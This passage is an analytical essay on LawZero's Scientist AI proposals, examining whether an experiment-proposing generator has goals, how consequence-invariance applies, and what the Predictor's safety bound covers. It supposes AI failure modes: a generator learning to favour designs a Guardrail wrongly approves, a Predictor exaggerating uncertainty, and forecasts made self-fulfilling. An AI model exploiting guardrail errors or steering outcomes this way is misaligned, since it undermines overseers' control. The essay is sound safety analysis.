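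They also warn that a system that designs experiments might tamper with the sources of its information gain. They propose excluding such actions from the experiment's scope and having the system reason about a world in which its own computations play no part. This should prevent plans that rewrite the system's code, but a plan can also interfere with the well or the instrument. Someone has to tell the system which changes are allowed, because adding dye to the water to trace a leak is a legitimate experiment, while adding chlorine just before taking a sample spoils the result.

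Calculating EIG correctly already gives some protection because, as with the delusion box, an experiment whose result is certain in advance has an EIG of zero. The greater danger is that the estimator might be wrong and predict a large gain from a spoiled measurement.

### The disclaimer of March 2026

In LawZero's March 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that scientifically useful experiments can do harm, but say that the Scientist AI neither performs experiments nor wants to understand more than it can deduce from past data. If two theories fit the data equally well, it "rests in that ambiguity" and averages their predictions. For example, if one theory gives the well a 90% chance of contamination next spring and the other gives it 20%, the system reports 55%.

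As in the 2025 proposal, people run the experiments. The two documents differ over the drive to resolve uncertainty. Fornasiere and colleagues disclaim such a drive, but a network trained to propose experiments that distinguish between theories has something like it.

According to the Scientist AI proposals, users also have no way to instill a drive to seek information. That is right about the Predictor, because asking it a question doesn't change it. But a user can calculate expected information gain (EIG) by asking it how probable the first theory is and how likely contamination next spring is under each theory. If it answers 50%, 90% and 20%, a perfect test next spring has an EIG of 0.397 bits. A short program could repeat this for thousands of designs and send the one with the highest EIG to a laboratory. The claim therefore holds only for the Predictor, and a larger system built around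 it could still seek information.

The March overview also contains a generator, but it produces hypotheses, arguments and questions. Fornasiere and colleagues hold it to a lower standard of neutrality than the Predictor, because the Predictor evaluates the generator's output. They compare this to a mathematical proof, which a reliable checker can verify even if an untrustworthy author wrote it.

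An experiment generator would probably fall under the same lower standard, although the overview doesn't discuss one. The comparison works well for checking a proposed experiment, since a neutral Predictor can estimate both its danger and its EIG. It works less well for choosing between experiments because, just as checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving, checking a proposed experiment doesn't show whether the generator left out the one the villagers most needed.

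### The Predictor and the Scaffold of July 2026

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Its Predictor approximates the Bayesian posterior given a broad prior and a fixed dataset. Before training, a process called contextualization separates direct observations from people's claims. For example, the dataset records a laboratory's nitrate measurement as a fact, but it records an owner's statement that the water is clean only as something the owner said.

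The central requirement is consequence-invariance, which means that engineers may not reward, adjust or select a Predictor because of the effects of its answers, whether they have observed those effects, predicted them or merely want them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to be right. Rewarding a system in training for accurate forecasts of events it could influence would similarly encourage it to make its forecasts come true. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers when someone asks, as long as training doesn't favour some effects over others.

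Results that arrive after deployment don't enter the current training run. People can add them to a larger dataset for training a later Predictor. Any agency the system needs goes into the Scaffold, the explicit code around the Predictor. The Scaffold must choose by criteria that people can inspect and audit.

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a competitive AI would have to run experiments and gather information. They reply that the Scaffold or people can do this while the Predictor remains non-agentic. They also require calls to tools such as databases and simulations to reduce the error in the Predictor's answer to the current question. If a learned component selects the calls, its measure of success should be a reduction in J, the training loss that measures how far the Predictor is from the correct posterior.

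Taken literally, this rule assigns no value to a new measurement. Suppose the existing data support a 50% chance of contamination and the Predictor reports 50%. Its answer already matches the posterior, so testing the well can't reduce the error. The test would instead change the posterior, to 90% or 10%. A component that followed the rule would assign value to a long calculation but not to a laboratory test, whereas the 2025 generator is rewarded for the kind of information a laboratory test provides.

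Bengio and colleagues may not intend the rule this strictly, since database searches can also bring in new evidence. They leave the design of agents with tools outside the paper's scope, so in the July argument they neither adopt the 2025 generator nor explain how to replace it.

### What the safety bound covers

The main theorem in the July paper limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The designers first specify a harmful event. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than an agreed amount, compared with never answering at all. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) The theorem is

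probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same loss. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to miss the danger on 10,000 separate occasions before the harm occurred. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of Predictors would make all of them. They offer this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal towards dangerous Predictors.

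The theorem takes only a few lines of algebra to prove, so its force depends on the arguments that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute either number directly in practice. Experiments could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that R is small.

The bound doesn't cover an experiment generator, because engineers would train that network based on the expected effects of its proposals. It indirectly supports a system that contains one, by making the Predictor's errors about harm less likely to combine to allow a dangerous series of experiments.

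That support is weaker if the generator learns which designs the Guardrail approves. Engineers might reasonably give rejected designs a reward of zero to avoid wasting proposals. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 possible designs are dangerous and the Guardrail wrongly approves ten of them. If those ten have an EIG of 5 bits each and the 9,000 safe designs have 1 bit each, a generator that samples approved designs in proportion to EIG picks a dangerous one 0.55% of the time. If engineers raise the rewards to the eighth power to get better experiments, that rises to 99.8%. Consequence-invariance does not push the Predictor towards such errors, but another network can still find them. The July paper's proof does not cover adversarial queries.

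### Whether the generator has a goal by its authors' own test

Bengio and colleagues (2025) explain their symmetry test by saying that having a goal involves an arbitrary choice between that goal and its negation. This version of the test gives different results for the Predictor and the experiment generator.

Reversing the Predictor's objective would reward it for giving low probabilities to whatever the data support. The data are a reason to reject that objective, which is why Bengio and colleagues regard accurate prediction as a natural consequence of making observations. Reversing the generator's objective would reward it for proposing the least informative experiments, and the data give no reason to reject that, because they bear on which theories are probable and not on whether anyone should find out more. The system described in March gives an accurate account of the world without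 trying to reduce its uncertainty.

Someone therefore has to choose to reward information, and training builds that choice into the generator. By this version of the test, the generator has a goal, which is epistemic because the reward is expected information gain.

The 2025 paper suggests three replies, although its authors make these points about AI systems more generally and applying them to the generator is an inference:

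- **Memory.** They argue that a goal-directed system needs a persistent state to keep track of its goal, whereas the Scientist AI starts afresh with every query. This reply is weak here. The generator's weights persist between queries, and they encode the preference for information even if it remembers none of its earlier proposals.
- **Limited actions.** They argue that loss of control requires affordances and intelligence as well as goals. A generator that only lists designs for people to consider can do little by itself. This is a good reply as long as people really consider the designs before running them.
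- **Narrowness.** They accept that some agents may be safe if their knowledge and actions stay within one domain, and mention an AI that operates a drug discovery robot. They could therefore grant that the generator is a weak agent and still defend its use.

According to the second and third replies, the generator may have a goal, but the goal does little harm. This is easier to defend than the claim that the whole research system has no goals.

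### Whether consequence-invariance permits the generator's training

The components differ in how they may depend on consequences:

| Component | What it does | Role of consequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor | Returns the probability of a statement | It may predict them, but training may not select it for them |
| Guardrail | Uses the Predictor to estimate harm | It blocks outputs because of predicted harm |
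| Scaffold | Calls the other parts and decides what to release or do | It may use them through explicit, audited criteria |
| EIG estimator of 2025 | Predicts how much an experiment would teach | It predicts one of them |
| Experiment generator of 2025 | Proposes experiments | Training rewards it for a predicted one |

If consequence-invariance applied to the generator, its training would violate the rule, because the reward depends on how the system's beliefs would change after someone ran the proposed experiment. Fornasiere and colleagues also write that the rule excludes training a system for its anticipated future performance. Expected information gain (EIG) is a measure of such performance, since it equals the expected improvement in a logarithmic score once the result is known.

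But the rule applies only to the Predictor, so the 2025 generator is compatible with it as long as the generator's reward never affects the Predictor's training. Training the two networks together to increase that reward would favour a Predictor that exaggerates its uncertainty, because doing so can raise the calculated EIG. For example, if the data support a 90% chance that the well is contaminated, the 90%-accurate test has an EIG of 0.211 bits. If the Predictor reported 50% instead, the calculated EIG would rise to 0.531 bits.

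A technique from the July paper could prevent this. Bengio and colleagues suggest blocking the training signals that pass from predictions about the future back into beliefs about the past. Engineers could put the same kind of block between the generator and the Predictor, though the paper doesn't discuss this use.

Formally, consequence-invariance requires training to treat two Predictors alike if they differ only by a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A reward that favours one future over an equally likely mirror image of it fails this condition.

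Bengio and colleagues illustrate consequence invariance with a number that moves one step left or right at a time, partly in response to the Predictor's forecasts. Exchanging left and right turns a path towards +3 into a path towards −3, so a consequence-invariant Predictor can't steer the number towards +3 from both sides. But the exchange leaves zero where it is, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition doesn't prevent steering towards zero.

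Like zero in this example, expected information gain (EIG) is unchanged by these relabellings, because it depends only on probabilities, which they preserve. If engineers extended the formal condition to experiment generators, a reward for information would satisfy it, even though such a reward breaks the informal rule against rewarding consequences. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relation between the two versions to future work. This extension is an inference from their definitions, but it suggests that a condition built on symmetry can exclude a preference for clean water over contaminated water without excluding a preference for finding out whether the water is clean.

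### How experiments shape the next Predictor

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues note that feeding the system's own outputs and new observations into its next query would turn it into an agent, which they want to avoid. In their research cycle, people run the experiments, and the new observations go into the training data instead. This is slower and easier to supervise, but the system's earlier choices still influence its later beliefs.

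The July argument assumes that the prior and the dataset serve purely epistemic purposes. Bengio and colleagues think it would be difficult to select data so that the resulting posterior causes a particular effect, and very unlikely to happen by accident. Their analysis excludes deliberate attacks of this kind. They also point out that the Predictor gains nothing by manipulating future data, because its current training run uses a fixed dataset. This answer is convincing for the Predictor, but it doesn't cover the generator, whose reward depends on what future data are expected to show.

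Choosing data for their information need not make a dataset less neutral. Bengio and colleagues require the growing dataset to become fully informative about the causal structure of the world, as measured by the mutual information between the data and the possible causal models. An experiment's expected information gain about those models is the expected increase in this mutual information, so a generator that targets all the models would help to meet the requirement.

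A generator with a narrow target could fill the next dataset with accurate records that contain very little about harm, like a manufacturer that studies only whether its product works. A Guardrail based on the next Predictor would have little information about the harms it is supposed to prevent. Bengio and colleagues concede that it is a separate question whether the data contain enough information to assess the relevant hazards, and their theorems don't settle it.

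An unintentional mistake can also persist from one Predictor to the next. Suppose limited data lead the Predictor to give a toxic chemical a 99.9% chance of being harmless. A 90%-accurate toxicity test then has an EIG of only 0.0025 bits, so a proportional sampler would propose it about 200 times less often than the same test on a question at 50%. The experiment that would correct the mistake is therefore unlikely to happen, and the Guardrail shares the mistake because it relies on the same Predictor. This can happen even if no part of the system has a goal of preserving the mistake. People can reduce the problem by reserving some experiments for checks that the model rates as having little value, but they have to choose which checks to run.

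The next Predictor also needs the reason for each measurement. Otherwise it could treat a test that the generator ordered for its EIG as evidence of contamination, as if an owner had ordered the test because the water smelled bad. The July paper requires contextualized claims to include their source and date, but it doesn't require direct measurements to include the reason they were made. Adding it would be a simple improvement.

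Developers could still let the consequences of experiments shape the system over a longer period. Suppose they train several versions of the system, run each version's experiments for a year, and keep the prior and settings of the version whose discoveries were most successful. Each Predictor would have trained on a fixed dataset, but the developers would be selecting the whole design for its effects. The July paper forbids choosing among saved versions of a Predictor in this way. Applying the same rule across successive systems would prevent this too, but developers would have to ignore evidence about which designs are most useful.

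### Harm and the choices left to the Scaffold

The July proof covers only misalignment that arises within a single Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, interactions between several Predictors, and the safety of agentic Scaffolds. In their conclusion, they list safety cases for these Scaffolds as future work. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, describes agentic extensions as a current research direction. A system that chose and ran its own experiments would be one of these extensions.

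Designers also have to define harm. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult normative question and write that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They add that their theorem holds for any harmful event the designers specify, even if the definition is imperfect. But if the designers define harm only as sewage in the well, the Guardrail can approve an experiment that kills fish downstream.

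Someone must also choose how the Guardrail measures harm. Suppose the July rule for releasing answers also applied to experiments, with a limit of 1 on the rise in natural log-odds. A borehole that raises the risk of sewage from 0.1% to 1.1% increases the log-odds by 2.4, so the Guardrail blocks it. A borehole that raises the risk from 10% to 11% increases them by only 0.11, so the Guardrail approves it. Both boreholes add one percentage point of risk, but the rule is stricter about wells that were safer to begin with, which some people would want and others would not.

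The rule also treats doing nothing as the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues limit their analysis to cases where this is reasonable, and say that cases where doing nothing is itself risky need separate treatment. The village well is such a case, because people may keep drinking contaminated water if nobody tests it. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that many individually acceptable releases could add up to a larger risk, so a system that runs a long series of experiments would also need a limit on the total risk.

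A Scaffold could choose experiments more openly than the 2025 generator does. It could query the Predictor for the probabilities of the theories and outcomes, calculate each design's EIG with a short formula, subtract costs set by people, and remove designs that the Guardrail rejects. The target, costs and limits would all be in code an auditor can read. This arrangement is an inference from the July requirements, but it fits them better than a trained generator, whose preferences are spread across its weights.

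Engineers might still need a trained generator to suggest designs, because there are too many possible designs to list. The Scaffold could recalculate the EIG of each suggestion, but auditors would also have to examine which experiments the generator never suggests.
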